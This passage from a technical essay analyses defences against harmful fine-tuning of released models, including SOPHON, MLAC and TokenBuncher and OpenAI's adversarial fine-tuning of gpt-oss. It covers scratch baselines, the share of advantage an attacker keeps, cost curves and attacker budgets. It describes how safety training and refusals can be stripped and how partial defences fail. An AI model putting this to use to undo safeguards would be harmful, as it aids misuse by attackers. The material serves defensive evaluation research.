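$$84.8 - \max(15.2, \; 62.7) = 22.1 \text{ points}$$

The other 47.5 points come from making the released model worse than what the attacker already has. The reviewers who accepted the SOPHON paper for the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy listed this among their concerns.

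The same calculation works for the other restricted datasets and network designs that Deng and colleagues tested. STL-10 and CINIC-10 are photograph collections similar to CIFAR-10, SVHN contains digits from house numbers, and MNIST contains handwritten digits.

| Network and restricted task | From scratch | Unprotected | Protected | Apparent drop | Effective drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAFormer, CIFAR-10 | 62.7% | 84.8% | 15.2% | 69.6 | 22.1 |
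| CAFormer, STL-10 | 46.3% | 71.7% | 11.0% | 60.7 | 25.4 |
| CAFormer, CINIC-10 | 51.3% | 74.4% | 8.8% | 65.6 | 23.1 |
| CAFormer, SVHN | 84.8% | 93.2% | 19.6% | 73.6 | 8.4 |
| CAFormer, MNIST | 98.4% | 99.0% | 11.8% | 87.2 | 0.6 |
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 | 61.5% | 70.9% | 16.7% | 54.2 | 9.4 |
| VGG, CIFAR-10 | 78.8% | 84.6% | 18.0% | 66.6 | 5.8 |
| ResNet-34, CIFAR-10 | 70.0% | 73.4% | 11.9% | 61.5 | 3.4 |
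| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 72.1% | 71.5% | 12.0% | 59.5 | 0 |

The apparent drop is always more than 50 points. It is largest for MNIST, where the attacker loses almost nothing because a network trained from scratch learns the task nearly perfectly. With ResNet-18, the network trained from scratch did slightly better than the unprotected one, so there was no advantage for SOPHON to remove. CAFormer, the network in the main experiment, gained much more from its released weights on CIFAR-10 than the other four designs did.

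Even 22.1 points may overstate the defence's effect. Deng and colleagues gave each fresh network the same design as the released one, but an attacker who starts from scratch can choose any design. VGG, the smallest of the five networks with 9.6 million weights, reached 78.8% on CIFAR-10 from random weights in the same number of passes. An attacker who can't use the protected CAFormer could train a VGG instead, which reduces the effective drop to 6.0 points. Better training settings for the fresh network could reduce it further.

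### Image generation

Deng and colleagues also protected a diffusion model, which learns to generate images by removing noise. It had been trained on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 categories, and the restricted task was generating faces. Reversing the normal training again caused instability, so they trained the model to predict zero noise when given a face.

They measured the error in predicting noise, where lower is better. After 15 passes through the face images, the error was 0.445 for the unprotected model, 0.483 for a model trained from scratch and 0.750 for the protected model. An attacker can train from scratch instead of using the protected model, so the defence adds only 0.038 to the attacker's error, not the 0.305 difference between the protected and unprotected models. The protected model was still improving, and its error fell to 0.705 after 20 passes.

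Pre-training clearly helped with faces. Before any fine-tuning, the unprotected model's error on faces was 0.477, slightly lower than the fresh model's error after 20 passes. An attacker without the released weights would therefore have needed a full training run to match the released model's starting performance. The protection raised the error on the original images from 0.478 to 0.500. That increase is more than half the attacker's effective loss, although errors on different image collections are only roughly comparable.

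These figures measure how well the models remove noise. The paper's sample pictures test the same ability, since the models start from real faces with noise added. The pictures show that the protected model can barely restore a face, but not how convincing a face the fresh model could generate from pure noise.

### What small models can tell us about large ones

Small models are good for testing whether a defence of this kind is possible, and they make it practical to run the scratch baseline repeatedly, on several datasets and designs. The two papers show that a network can do its original task well and still be a very poor starting point for another task, at least under the attacks tested.

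The methods have not worked well on a large language model. Tamirisa and colleagues adapted both to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which has about 150 times as many weights as CAFormer, to block knowledge of biosecurity, chemical security and cybersecurity. Without a defence, the model answered about 68% of general knowledge questions correctly, where guessing would score 25%. The adapted SOPHON reduced this to between 23% and 27%, so it had destroyed the model. The model's low scores on questions about the blocked subjects after fine-tuning therefore don't show that the defence worked.

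The adapted MLAC left a model that still worked, but with general knowledge scores between 36% and 49%. After fine-tuning attacks, the defended model averaged 51% on the biosecurity questions, 34% on chemical security and 35% on cybersecurity, compared with 71%, 48% and 46% for the undefended model. Some of that reduction is probably due to general damage to the model, especially for cybersecurity, where the general score had fallen furthest.

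Tamirisa and colleagues traced part of the difficulty to MLAC's reversed cross-entropy. When they tried a capped version of it in their own method, the error rose sharply in the first few simulated steps but stayed low in later ones, so the defence disrupted the start of the attack without preventing its recovery. They were presenting a competing method, so someone else might find a better adaptation of MLAC or SOPHON, but they report tuning both extensively.

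Deng and colleagues suggest that the two aims may be easier to combine in larger networks, because accuracy on the original task after protection generally rose with size, from 91.2% for VGG to 96.2% for CAFormer. But the larger networks were also more accurate before protection, and SOPHON reduced accuracy by 3.4 to 4.2 points in all five networks, with little sign of a trend by size. The largest network also had fewer than six times as many weights as the smallest, which was probably too narrow a range to settle the question.

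Preserving permitted uses was also much easier in these experiments than it would be for a general-purpose model. SOPHON's classifier had to keep recognising ten kinds of object, and the MLAC model had to keep recognising professions. A general-purpose model has to retain a vast range of abilities, some closely related to the restricted one, as general biology is to virology. Neither paper tested whether people could still fine-tune the protected model for a permitted task that the defender had not trained it on.

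## How should partial success be read?

In Deng and colleagues' main CIFAR-10 experiment, partial success could mean any accuracy between about 63% and 85%. A report of partial success should therefore state the accuracy, because an attacker gains almost nothing from the released weights at 64% and nearly their full benefit at 84%.

### Retained advantage

A simple number is the share of the original advantage that the attacker still gets:

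$$R = \frac{P - S}{U - S}$$

$P$ is the protected model's score, $S$ the scratch baseline and $U$ the unprotected baseline. The numerator is $E_{\text{data}}$ for the protected model, and the denominator is $E_{\text{data}}$ for the unprotected one. Henderson and colleagues did not calculate this ratio, which simply divides one value of their measure by another. In the invented example, $P$ was 70%, $S$ was 60% and $U$ was 85% after 20 passes, so the retained advantage is 10/25, or 0.4.

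A value near 1 means the defence did almost nothing. In the main CIFAR-10 experiment, when the attacker trains all the weights, non-transferable learning scores 0.98 and SOPHON scores −2.1. As with $E_{\text{data}}$, any value below 0 should count as 0.

A very negative value doesn't show that a defence is especially thorough. At the lowest learning rate that Deng and colleagues tried, the protected model scored 1.0% after 20 passes, on a task where guessing scores 10%. A network can score that far below chance only if it still has some information about which answer is right.

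The ratio misleads when the two baselines are close together. On MNIST they were 0.6 points apart, so a protected model at 98.7% would have a retained advantage of 0.5 while beating the scratch baseline by only 0.3 points, which is no more than the standard deviation of the scratch runs. The ratio misleads even more when the unprotected model does worse than the one trained from scratch. At the highest learning rate, the average scores were 62.8% from scratch, 41.9% for the unprotected model and 39.2% for the protected one. The formula gives 1.13, which suggests that the attacker kept the whole advantage, but on average neither released model was worth using. The ratio is therefore meaningful only if $U$ is clearly above $S$, and readers need the three scores as well.

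### When the curves cross

In most of their tests, Deng and colleagues attacked with an optimiser called Momentum, and the protected model's accuracy hardly changed. They also tried three adaptive optimisers, which adjust the update size separately for each weight. The table below shows the results for one of these, Adadelta. The last row comes from a run that they extended by 30 passes.

| Passes through the data | From scratch | Unprotected | Protected | Retained advantage |
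|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49.5% | 80.1% | 9.8% | −1.30 |
| 5 | 59.7% | 86.6% | 12.3% | −1.76 |
| 10 | 60.8% | 87.1% | 17.6% | −1.64 |
| 15 | 63.6% | 87.3% | 31.4% | −1.36 |
| 20 | 64.4% | 87.3% | 56.4% | −0.35 |
| 50 | about 65.4% | about 87.3% | 78.8% | about 0.61 |

The two approximate scores are inferences. Deng and colleagues say that the extended runs beat training from scratch by 10.1 to 13.4 points, which implies a scratch score of about 65.4% for Adadelta. They give no score for the unprotected model in the longer run, but it had stopped improving by the fifteenth pass.

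An evaluator who stopped after 20 passes would have concluded that the defence had removed the whole advantage, but after 50 passes the attacker had about three-fifths of it. With Adam, another adaptive optimiser, the retained advantage similarly rose from −0.50 after 20 passes to about 0.41 after 50. This is a little surprising, because SOPHON uses Adam in its simulated attacks. But those simulations last only 50 steps each, and the real attack ran for thousands.

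Deng and colleagues describe the extended results as "slightly better than training from scratch" and significantly below the unprotected model. That description is fairer for Adam, at 75.6%, but it should be reversed for Adadelta, whose 78.8% is 13.4 points above the scratch score and 8.5 below the unprotected one.

The extra passes are also not much of an obstacle. Zloczower and colleagues repeat the advice in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that there are few realistic situations in which an attacker can run 100 iterations but not 1,000. They recommend plotting the attacker's results against the amount of training, and call these plots cost curves. If a curve is still rising at the end of the test, as Adadelta's was after 20 passes, the evaluator stopped too early to tell how well the attack would eventually do.

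The verdict after 50 passes also depends on which model is trained from scratch. The 65.4% comes from a fresh CAFormer, but after 20 passes the fresh VGG had already matched the protected model's 78.8%.

### Score, cost and data can disagree

Retained advantage compares scores at a fixed amount of compute. The alternative is to fix the score and compare the compute needed to reach it, as $E_{\text{compute}}$ does. Deng and colleagues make this kind of comparison when they say that an attacker needs ten times the effort to beat the scratch baseline, 40 to 50 passes instead of three or four. However, the two runs don't end at the same score. A fresh network had not yet reached 60% after five passes, and the protected model was heading for 78.8%.

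Reading the Adadelta curves at fixed targets gives a cleaner comparison:

| Target accuracy | Unprotected | From scratch | Protected | Cheapest route once the defence is in place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | under 1 pass | 1 to 5 passes | 15 to 20 passes | From scratch, 1 to 5 passes |
| 60% | under 1 pass | 5 to 10 passes | 20 to 50 passes | From scratch, 5 to 10 passes |
| 75% | under 1 pass | not reached | 20 to 50 passes | Protected model, 20 to 50 passes |

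SOPHON did all that a defence can do against an attacker who needs only 50% or 60% accuracy, because starting from the released weights no longer saves any training. It only increased the training needed to reach 75%. A CAFormer trained from scratch on the restricted images levelled off about ten points lower, so the released weights still let an attacker reach an accuracy that this design could not reach from those images alone.

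The added training was at least 20 times what the unprotected model needed. But at the paper's count of 250 steps per pass, 50 passes is 12,500 steps, and SOPHON ran 120,000 steps of simulated fine-tuning to make that added training necessary. The defender has to do this only once, though, while every attacker has to repeat the added training unless they share the result.

Data is a third resource the attacker needs, and counting it can change how a defence is judged. The extended runs reused the same images, so the attacker needed more computation but no new examples. If labelled images are scarce and computation is plentiful, a defence of this sort hinders the attacker very little. A defence that forced the attacker to collect ten times as many examples might look weak on a plot of training steps but still stop most attackers.

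A large relative increase can also be small in absolute terms. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) pre-trained language models of up to about a billion weights, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. They removed the documents most related to medicine from the training text. For some models, they also inserted training steps at regular intervals that made the model worse at predicting some of the removed documents. They then fine-tuned each model on medical research papers until it predicted such papers as well as a model pre-trained on all the text.

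For the largest model, the attacker needed about 100,000 tokens (words or parts of words) of fine-tuning when removing documents was the only defence. Adding the suppression steps raised this 20-fold, to 2.09 million. But as Glarou and Jaggi point out, that is only 0.010% of the tokens used in its pre-training. Anyone who can fine-tune a model at all can do that much training.

The choice of measure also changed how the methods compared. Suppression was far ahead on the number of tokens the attack needed. Against a rival method, which blanked out individual medical words and phrases instead of whole documents, the attack needed 230,000 tokens, about a ninth as many as against suppression. Yet when Glarou and Jaggi continued the attack to 0.08% of the pre-training amount, the two methods ended up about equal on medical questions.

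### Averages hide the attacker's best run

With Adagrad, the third adaptive optimiser, the protected model averaged 49.8% after the extended training, well below the 64.2% that a fresh network had reached after 20 passes. This gives a retained advantage of about −0.7. However, the standard deviation was 32.4 points. Deng and colleagues say they repeated each experiment five times, so the results must have been very far apart.

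The published figures are enough to show that at least one run beat the baseline. For any set of scores with mean $\mu$, lowest value $m$ and highest value $M$,

$$\text{variance} \le (M - \mu)(\mu - m)$$

Accuracy can't be below zero, so the best run's accuracy $M$ must be at least $\mu + \text{variance}/\mu$, where $\mu$ is the mean accuracy. This minimum is 70.9% if the standard deviation was calculated by dividing by the number of runs, and 66.6% if it was calculated by dividing by one less. Both are above the scratch baseline. The figures would closely fit, for example, two runs stuck at 10% and three at about 76%, which would give a retained advantage of roughly 0.6 in the runs that worked.

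An attacker can train several models, test each one and keep the best. If three runs in five succeed, three attempts give a 94% chance of at least one success. The mean across runs describes an attacker who trains only once.

The same thing seems to have happened in a shorter test. At the highest learning rate with Momentum, the protected model averaged 39.2% after 20 passes, with a standard deviation of 34.8. If there were again five runs, the best reached at least 63.9%, slightly above the 62.8% average for training from scratch. SOPHON may therefore have failed in some runs even without the extra 30 passes or an adaptive optimiser.

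For language models, Hossain and colleagues report both the highest harmfulness score from any attack and the average across malicious attacks. They treat the average as a rough guide to how much searching an attacker would have to do, which seems the right use for it. When a defence is judged by the strongest attack, the scratch baseline must also be the best of the same number of runs, although the fresh networks in these experiments varied so little that this would hardly matter.

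### Fixed thresholds

So far, every reading has been relative to what the attacker could do without the released weights. *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* uses a fixed limit instead. The defender chooses a measure of harm $f$, such as the output of a classifier that detects toxic text, and a maximum acceptable value $\varphi$. Strong resistance requires that

$$f(M^*_t) \le \varphi \quad \text{for every number of training steps } t$$

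where $M^*_t$ is the protected model after $t$ steps of harmful fine-tuning. With weak resistance, the inequality holds only up to some number of steps, which the defender tries to maximise.

By this standard, the protected CAFormer had weak resistance under Adadelta. It stayed below a limit of 50% accuracy for at least 15 passes, and below a limit of 70% for at least 20. But a fresh network exceeded 50% soon after its first pass, so most of the delay at that limit gives no protection against an attacker who trains from scratch. A scratch run is still needed when there is a limit on harm, because it shows how much of the delay an attacker could avoid.

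For a model with safety training, the same paper prefers to set $\varphi$ at the model's harmfulness before any attack. It also considers a looser condition, which requires only that the defended model be less harmful after the attack than the undefended model is after a successful attack. The paper says that meeting this condition should not count as an actual defence, though it may be a useful first research goal on difficult datasets.

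The looser condition accepts any retained advantage below 1, so non-transferable learning would pass with 0.98. Such results are easy to present as progress because a bar chart shows the defended model below the undefended one, even though the attacker may barely notice the difference.

The fixed reading compares a protected model's accuracy with a danger threshold, while the relative reading measures how much of the advantage over training from scratch the attacker keeps. The two can conflict in either direction. Suppose that a task becomes dangerous at 80% accuracy and that fine-tuning an unprotected model reaches 90%. If training from scratch reaches 30%, a protected model that reaches 70% leaves the attacker two-thirds of the advantage but is still below the threshold. If training from scratch reaches 78% instead, a protected model that reaches 81% leaves only a quarter of the advantage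 but is above the threshold.

The relative reading is right for judging what a defence contributed, or how much releasing a particular model adds to what attackers could already do. The fixed limit is right when harm depends mainly on whether anyone reaches a certain ability, and when the defender can justify the limit chosen. For most restricted tasks nobody knows exactly where the danger begins, but a developer can still compare the results with several plausible limits and see whether the conclusion changes.

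### What delay is worth

Casper and colleagues think that a defence can offer weak resistance at most. If they are right, whether an attacker's partial success is acceptable often depends mainly on how valuable the delay is.

Toner argues in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* that delay can be valuable if people use it. Training the best models gets more expensive over time, but the cost of reproducing any given level of ability falls quickly once somebody has reached it. A result that needs a world-class computing cluster can often be achieved on a good gaming chip only a couple of years later. It is therefore unrealistic to permanently prevent a specific danger, such as help with making a known pathogen.

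Toner calls the period between the first demonstration of a dangerous ability and its wide availability an "adaptation buffer". In that time, governments and companies can screen orders for synthetic DNA, stockpile protective equipment or help power grid operators improve their security. Toner supports limited measures that lengthen the buffer, and a defence against fine-tuning could be one of them. Lawfare makes a similar case for restricting early access to models that are good at finding software flaws, since repairing the flaws and distributing the fixes takes time. It adds that such buffers also delay the benefits of new models.

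How much time a defence buys depends on how fast costs fall. Suppose that a defence multiplies the cost of an attack by $\kappa$, and that the cost of any given amount of computation falls by a factor of $g$ each year. An attacker who could only just afford to fine-tune the unprotected model then has to wait

$$\frac{\ln \kappa}{\ln g} \text{ years}$$

A tenfold increase in cost creates a delay of 3.3 years if costs halve every year, or one year if they fall to a tenth every year. The delay grows with the logarithm of $\kappa$, so a hundredfold increase creates only twice the delay of a tenfold one.

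The defence doesn't delay attackers who can already afford the higher cost, so the absolute cost matters more than the multiple, and Glarou and Jaggi's 20-fold increase would deter nobody on a model of that size. It might be an obstacle on a much larger model if the multiple held. The delay also ends early if another developer releases a comparable undefended model or someone shares an unlocked copy.

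Toner concedes that a buffer may be too short. Several threats could arrive together, the necessary precautions could be very hard to put in place, or a new technique could suddenly make already downloaded models much more dangerous. A developer who defends a release on the grounds of delay should therefore be able to say roughly how long the delay will last and who will use it for what, because a delay that nobody uses to prepare only postpones the attacker's success.

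### Gaining the skill but ruining the model

A high score on the restricted task can also overstate the attacker's success, because fine-tuning may have damaged the rest of the model. Some defences are designed to cause this damage. CTRAP, one of the methods that Zloczower and colleagues tested, trains a model so that harmful fine-tuning will wreck its general ability.

Under CTRAP, the chat model Zephyr rose from 0.03 to 0.52 on a harmfulness scale of 0 to 1, while its accuracy on general tests fell from 57% to 50%. The attacker got a somewhat worse but still usable model. VAA is a defence that trains a model to keep its safe behaviour when its weights change slightly. With VAA, the model Qwen3 ended at 0.24 for harmfulness, and its general accuracy fell from 46% to 26%, roughly what guessing would give.

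Hossain and colleagues exclude attacks that make a model lose too much general knowledge. When they raised the limit on this loss from a tenth to a fifth, the highest harmfulness scores rose further, especially for two small models. The limit is therefore partly a matter of judgement, and they say that some attacks may succeed without preserving the model's general ability.

Whether the damage matters depends on the task. Someone who wants a classifier that guesses ethnicity from photographs doesn't care whether it can still recognise the objects it originally learned, and can keep an untouched copy of the released model for everything else. But the restricted knowledge needed to plan a cyberattack is useful only together with reasoning, fluent language and ordinary programming skill, which a second model can't easily supply separately. The evaluator should therefore test the general abilities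 that the restricted task depends on.

Requiring a minimum level of general ability also complicates the scratch baseline. A fresh network trained only on restricted data would fail any such requirement, however well it learned the restricted task. For language models, the fresh network therefore needs some general training too.

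## What counts as training from scratch for a large language model?

An image classifier can learn CIFAR-10 from random weights because the training images contain everything the task requires. To answer questions about virology, a language model needs a general grasp of language, which it can't learn from virology texts alone. Papers on language models therefore use "from scratch" to mean several different things, which cost anywhere from a few dollars to hundreds of millions. The meaning a paper chooses can change whether a defence is judged to succeed or fail.

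### Random weights and the restricted data alone

Applied literally to a language model, the definition from the image experiments means training a randomly initialised network of the same design on only the restricted data. This takes little compute, but the resulting model is nearly useless. The 100,000 tokens of medical text that undid document removal in Glarou and Jaggi's largest model were enough only because that model had already been trained on roughly 20 billion tokens of other text. A new network trained on the same 100,000 tokens, about the length of a novel, would learn little more than which words tend to follow which.

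Because a protected model has to stay fluent, a defence can hardly ever match this baseline on written answers, and missing it reveals little.

Multiple-choice tests can't distinguish a network that hasn't learned language from a fluent model that knows nothing about the subject, because both score 25% on questions with four options. A protected model that scores 25% after an attack matches both, but the comparison with the fluent model is the one that matters. A model pre-trained without the restricted data would better represent that fluent model.

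### A new general-purpose model

An attacker could also repeat the developer's whole process, pre-training a new model on general text and then teaching it the restricted subject. If they succeed, their model is as good as the unprotected one, so the scratch baseline equals the unprotected baseline. A defence can then meet the scratch baseline without lowering the attacker's score at all.

The retained advantage depends on what "from scratch" means. Tamirisa and colleagues report biosecurity scores of 71% for the undefended Llama-3 model and 51% for the one defended with MLAC. If "from scratch" means a network that can only guess, which scores 25%, the retained advantage is (51 − 25)/(71 − 25), or 0.57. If it means a new model as capable as the undefended one, the baseline is also 71%, so the denominator is zero and the retained advantage is undefined.

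Training a large language model from scratch is expensive, and money alone may not be enough. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) points out that training with large amounts of compute is a hard engineering problem, so access to the chips doesn't guarantee a powerful model.

### Instruction-tuning a base model

The cheapest form of training from scratch that produces a useful model starts from weights someone else has pre-trained. A model fresh from pre-training, called a base model, continues whatever text it receives and doesn't reliably answer questions. Developers turn it into an assistant by instruction tuning, which is further training on examples of requests and good answers, and they usually also teach it to refuse harmful requests. An attacker who has the base model can do the instruction tuning and leave out the refusals.

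Feng, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *TokenBuncher*, call this "instruction-tuning from scratch". Their paper presents a defence against attackers who use reinforcement learning, in which a model produces answers, a second model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. To show why an attacker would prefer to fine-tune the finished assistant, they compare the cost of their own attacks with that of three public instruction-tuning projects:

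| Training run | Model size (weights) | Examples | Processor time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues' attacks | 3 to 8 billion | – | 1.00 to 1.83 hours (H200) |
| Tulu 3 | 8 billion | 940,000 | 500 hours (H100) |
| InfinityInstruct | 7 billion | 1.5 million | 1,024 hours (H100) |
| Orca | 13 billion | 5 million | 2,560 hours (A100) |

They conclude that starting from a base model takes about 270 to 1,400 times as much computing time as their longest attack, which took 1.83 hours. The upper multiple, from Orca, is hard to interpret because Orca is larger than any model in that group of attacks and its developers used older, slower processors. Tulu 3, which gives the lower multiple, is a closer comparison because it has 8 billion weights, as does the model in the 1.83-hour attack. Even the lower multiple may be an overestimate for many attackers. The three projects set out to build good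 general assistants, and someone who only wants a model that complies could probably use far fewer examples.

At an assumed price of $3 per processor-hour, 500 to 2,560 hours would cost only about $1,500 to $7,700. With eight processors, the 500-hour run takes about two and a half days. Once a defence makes attacking the finished assistant cost this much, raising the cost further adds no protection, because the attacker can go back to the base model.

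Training from the base model is a suitable baseline for defences that protect refusals, which can't be usefully tested against a randomly initialised network. The base model has the knowledge but hasn't learned to refuse, so the comparison measures roughly what the attacker saves by starting from the finished assistant. This baseline applies only if an unprotected base model is available. If a developer protects the assistant but publishes its base model without protection, the defence can force an attacker to do no more work than instruction-tuning the base model. The same is true if the developer removes virology from the assistant but leaves it in the published base model.

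### Why researchers leave out attackers who can start over

A defence can change only the released weights, which an attacker who can train a model from scratch doesn't need. *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* excludes such attackers on the assumption that training a highly capable model will remain too expensive for most people.

Like Sakamoto and colleagues, Rosati and colleagues also exclude attackers who could distil the model. A distilled model has its own weights, so it doesn't inherit the protection. Distillation may cost much less than pre-training, so this exclusion probably rules out more attackers than the first.

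They distinguish two situations in which a defence might be useful. In what they call the safety regime, nobody is attacking, and the aim is to prevent accidental misuse and make safeguards harder to wear away. Training from scratch matters little as a baseline here, since someone who weakens a model's safeguards by accident isn't planning to train a replacement. In the security regime, motivated attackers have varying skills and budgets. For them, the cost of training from scratch is only an upper limit, and the real cost may be far lower. Rosati and colleagues prove that an informed attacker can undo many defences that slow down training, and that doing so increases the model's size only linearly.

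Excluding the wealthiest attackers changes the role of the baseline. For image classifiers, the baseline is a score the attacker could get by training from scratch instead of fine-tuning the released model. An attacker who can't afford to pre-train a language model can't get that score, so the baseline becomes the budget above which an attacker no longer needs the released weights.

Suppose that undoing the safety training of an unprotected model costs $200, that a defence raises this to $20,000, and that building an equivalent model costs $10 million. The outcome then depends on the attacker's budget:

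| Attacker's budget | Without the defence | With the defence |
|---|---|---|
| Under $200 | Fails | Fails |
| $200 to $20,000 | Succeeds | Fails |
| $20,000 to $10 million | Succeeds | Succeeds at a higher cost |
| Over $10 million | Succeeds | Succeeds, and could do so without the released weights |

The defence stops only the people in the second row. A perfect defence would also stop those in the third, but no defence can stop those in the fourth. The value of stopping the people in the second row depends on who they are. Casper and colleagues point out that thousands of steps of fine-tuning may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars, so a defence can multiply the number of steps an attacker needs and still stop almost nobody.

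Researchers differ widely on what counts as training from scratch. Feng and colleagues assume an attacker who can fine-tune a model but can't afford instruction tuning from a base model, which at $3 per processor-hour means a budget below about $1,500. When OpenAI tested its open-weight model gpt-oss, it assumed an attacker who might spend over a million dollars on computing but lacked the money and expertise to build such a model from scratch. A defence that holds against the first attacker may offer no protection against the second, even though both assumptions could accurately be described as excluding training from scratch.

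### Switching to another open-weight model

Few people would spend $10 million on a replacement if they could download one for free. Henderson and colleagues noted that restricting access therefore works only if every developer able to train a comparable model agrees to do the same. Defences against fine-tuning have this problem too. Even against someone who could never train from scratch, a defence can remove at most $U - A$, where $U$ is the unprotected baseline and $A$ is the attacker's best score with any other available model.

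OpenAI's study estimates both numbers for a real release. The company fine-tuned the larger gpt-oss model, which has about 120 billion weights, with the reinforcement learning methods it uses for its own products. One stage of training rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, which brought refusals close to zero and left general ability intact. OpenAI also trained the model on biology, where it could use a web browser, and on cybersecurity.

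OpenAI compared the fine-tuned gpt-oss's biology results with those of three leading open-weight models of the time, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. The fine-tuned model was about level with Kimi K2 on questions about practical laboratory know-how, and slightly better than DeepSeek's model at finding errors in laboratory protocols. On long written answers about biological threats, its score was within the margin of error of all three. It clearly beat all three only on a new test of troubleshooting laboratory procedures. The original gpt-oss also beat them on that test, so a defence against fine-tuning could not have removed the lead.

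On four tests run with SecureBio, a non-profit, the fine-tuned gpt-oss scored about 3 to 5 points higher on average than DeepSeek's model with a browser. If a perfect defence had made gpt-oss useless, an attacker who switched to DeepSeek's model would have scored only those few points lower.

The true loss was probably even smaller, because OpenAI didn't fine-tune the other open models in the same way and acknowledges that it therefore underestimated what they could do in the worst case. This makes its conclusion about the release more cautious, since gpt-oss looks further ahead of them than it was. But it also makes $A$ too low, which exaggerates what a defence could remove.

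In cybersecurity, OpenAI compared the model only with o3, one of its own closed models. Fine-tuning raised the score on professional-level hacking puzzles slightly, within the margin of error, and every version stayed below o3. No model completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints. They failed mostly because of general weaknesses, such as poor use of time and tools, so specialised training helped little. Here even $U$ was barely higher than the released model's score.

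For biology, OpenAI also compared the fine-tuned gpt-oss with a version of o3 that doesn't refuse. This version represented the most an attacker could get from a closed model by tricking it into answering or by splitting a harmful question into harmless parts. The fine-tuned gpt-oss beat it by one point on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and did worse on the other three. A closed model can therefore also be a fallback for attackers, though few would get as much from it as the unrestricted version offers.

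OpenAI judged the fine-tuned model against a fixed capability threshold as well as against other open models. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that OpenAI's safety advisers reviewed the tests and concluded that the model did not reach "High" capability in either domain. In biology, that level means giving novices meaningful help towards creating a known threat. The card also reports that on most of the biology evaluations, at least one other open model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss. Both findings contributed to the decision to publish the weights.

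The attacker's absolute score matters because small gains over existing models can add up. If each of ten successive releases scores 3 points higher than the best existing open model, every developer can say that its own release changed little, yet together they have raised the attacker's score by 30 points. OpenAI warns that a series of such releases could push open models to dangerous levels without any clear jump.

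As far as Casper and colleagues know, gpt-oss is the only leading open-weight model whose developer reported pre-release adversarial fine-tuning tests. For other models, nobody outside the developer can say how large $U - A$ was at release.

### How good the alternatives are now

The models in OpenAI's comparison are now more than a year old. When the Chinese developer Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026, it scored 55 on the general index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, reports that only one closed model, Claude Opus 5.5, scored higher, at 58. Moonshot published the weights in November. Stronger closed models have come out since. On 3 December, Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, put Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the closed frontier and Amazon's open-weight Ergo 177 days behind.

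These two figures show how rarely a defence can make a difference. Even if Amazon had protected Ergo perfectly, an attacker could have used Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scores higher on general tests. At any given time, most open-weight models have a more capable open-weight alternative.

General rankings are an imperfect guide to a restricted domain, though. *How far behind are open models?* compared open and closed models on 17 benchmarks and found that open models trailed by 4 to 6 months on public tests, but by 8 to 10 months on tests with private questions. In July 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute estimated a gap of 4 to 7 months in offensive cybersecurity (*Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5*, 2026). On three of the institute's newer simulated networks, Kimi K3.1 Pro did about as well as Claude Mythos 5, which represented the closed frontier in June.

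The best alternative also has to fit the attacker's budget. A very large open model may score higher than a protected small one but be too expensive for the attacker to fine-tune or even run. OpenAI's study mentions that models also differ in how easy they are to fine-tune, which test scores don't capture. A defence on a small, convenient model could therefore have some value even when a larger unprotected model scores higher.

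### The falling cost of starting over

Training from scratch gets cheaper too. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined results from 38 benchmarks into a single capability score for each of 179 models, and related that score to training computation:

$$C = k \ln F + b$$

Here $C$ is a model's capability, $F$ the computation used to train it, $k$ the benefit of adding computation, and $b$ the quality of the training methods. If $b$ rises by $\Delta b$ in a year, developers can reach the same capability with $e^{\Delta b / k}$ times less computation. Ho and colleagues estimated $k$ at 0.168 from three families of Llama models, and $\Delta b$ at 0.297 from leading models not trained by distillation. With these estimates, developers need about six times less computation each year to reach the same capability.

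For example, a training run that costs $10 million today would cost about $280,000 ($10 million divided by 36) in two years. This assumes that the rate continues, the price of computation stays the same and the attacker can use the improved methods.

The rate is very uncertain. The three Llama families gave different values of $k$, and the full range runs from no reduction to a 50-fold reduction per year. Measuring progress by the models with the best training methods, instead of the most capable models, gave a central estimate of ninefold per year. Older estimates for image classification are lower. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, found that the computation needed to match AlexNet, a landmark image classifier, fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, or about 1.7-fold per year. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*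 cites an analysis in which the computation needed halved every nine months, or fell about 2.5-fold per year.

| Assumed reduction per year | Cost of a $10 million run after two years |
|---|---|
| None (lowest estimate from Ho and colleagues) | $10 million |
| 1.7 times (Hernandez and Brown) | $3.4 million |
| 2.5 times (halving every nine months) | $1.6 million |
| 6 times (central estimate from Ho and colleagues) | $280,000 |
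| 9 times (their estimate from the best methods) | $120,000 |
| 50 times (their highest estimate) | $4,000 |

Cheaper hardware would lower all of these figures further. Hernandez and Brown observe that gains from hardware and from better methods multiply. But leading developers keep many of their methods secret, so an attacker may benefit from them late or never.

Better pre-training methods make training from scratch cheaper, but they do little for someone fine-tuning weights that are already public, because those weights don't change. The gap between the two costs therefore shrinks. In the example with a $200 attack and a $10 million replacement, a defence could make the attack at most 50,000 times more expensive at release. After two years at the sixfold rate, that limit would fall to about 1,400 times.

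A defence stops affecting the attacker's costs once a replacement is cheaper to build than the protected model is to attack. If building the replacement costs $C_S$ at release, attacking the protected model costs $C_P$, and the first cost falls by a factor of $r$ each year while the second stays the same, this happens after

$$\frac{\ln (C_S / C_P)}{\ln r} \text{ years}$$

If $C_S$ is $10 million and $r$ is 6, a defence that raises the cost of an attack to $20,000 remains relevant for about three and a half years. A defence that raises it to $1 million is much stronger at first, but training from scratch becomes cheaper than the attack after 15 months.

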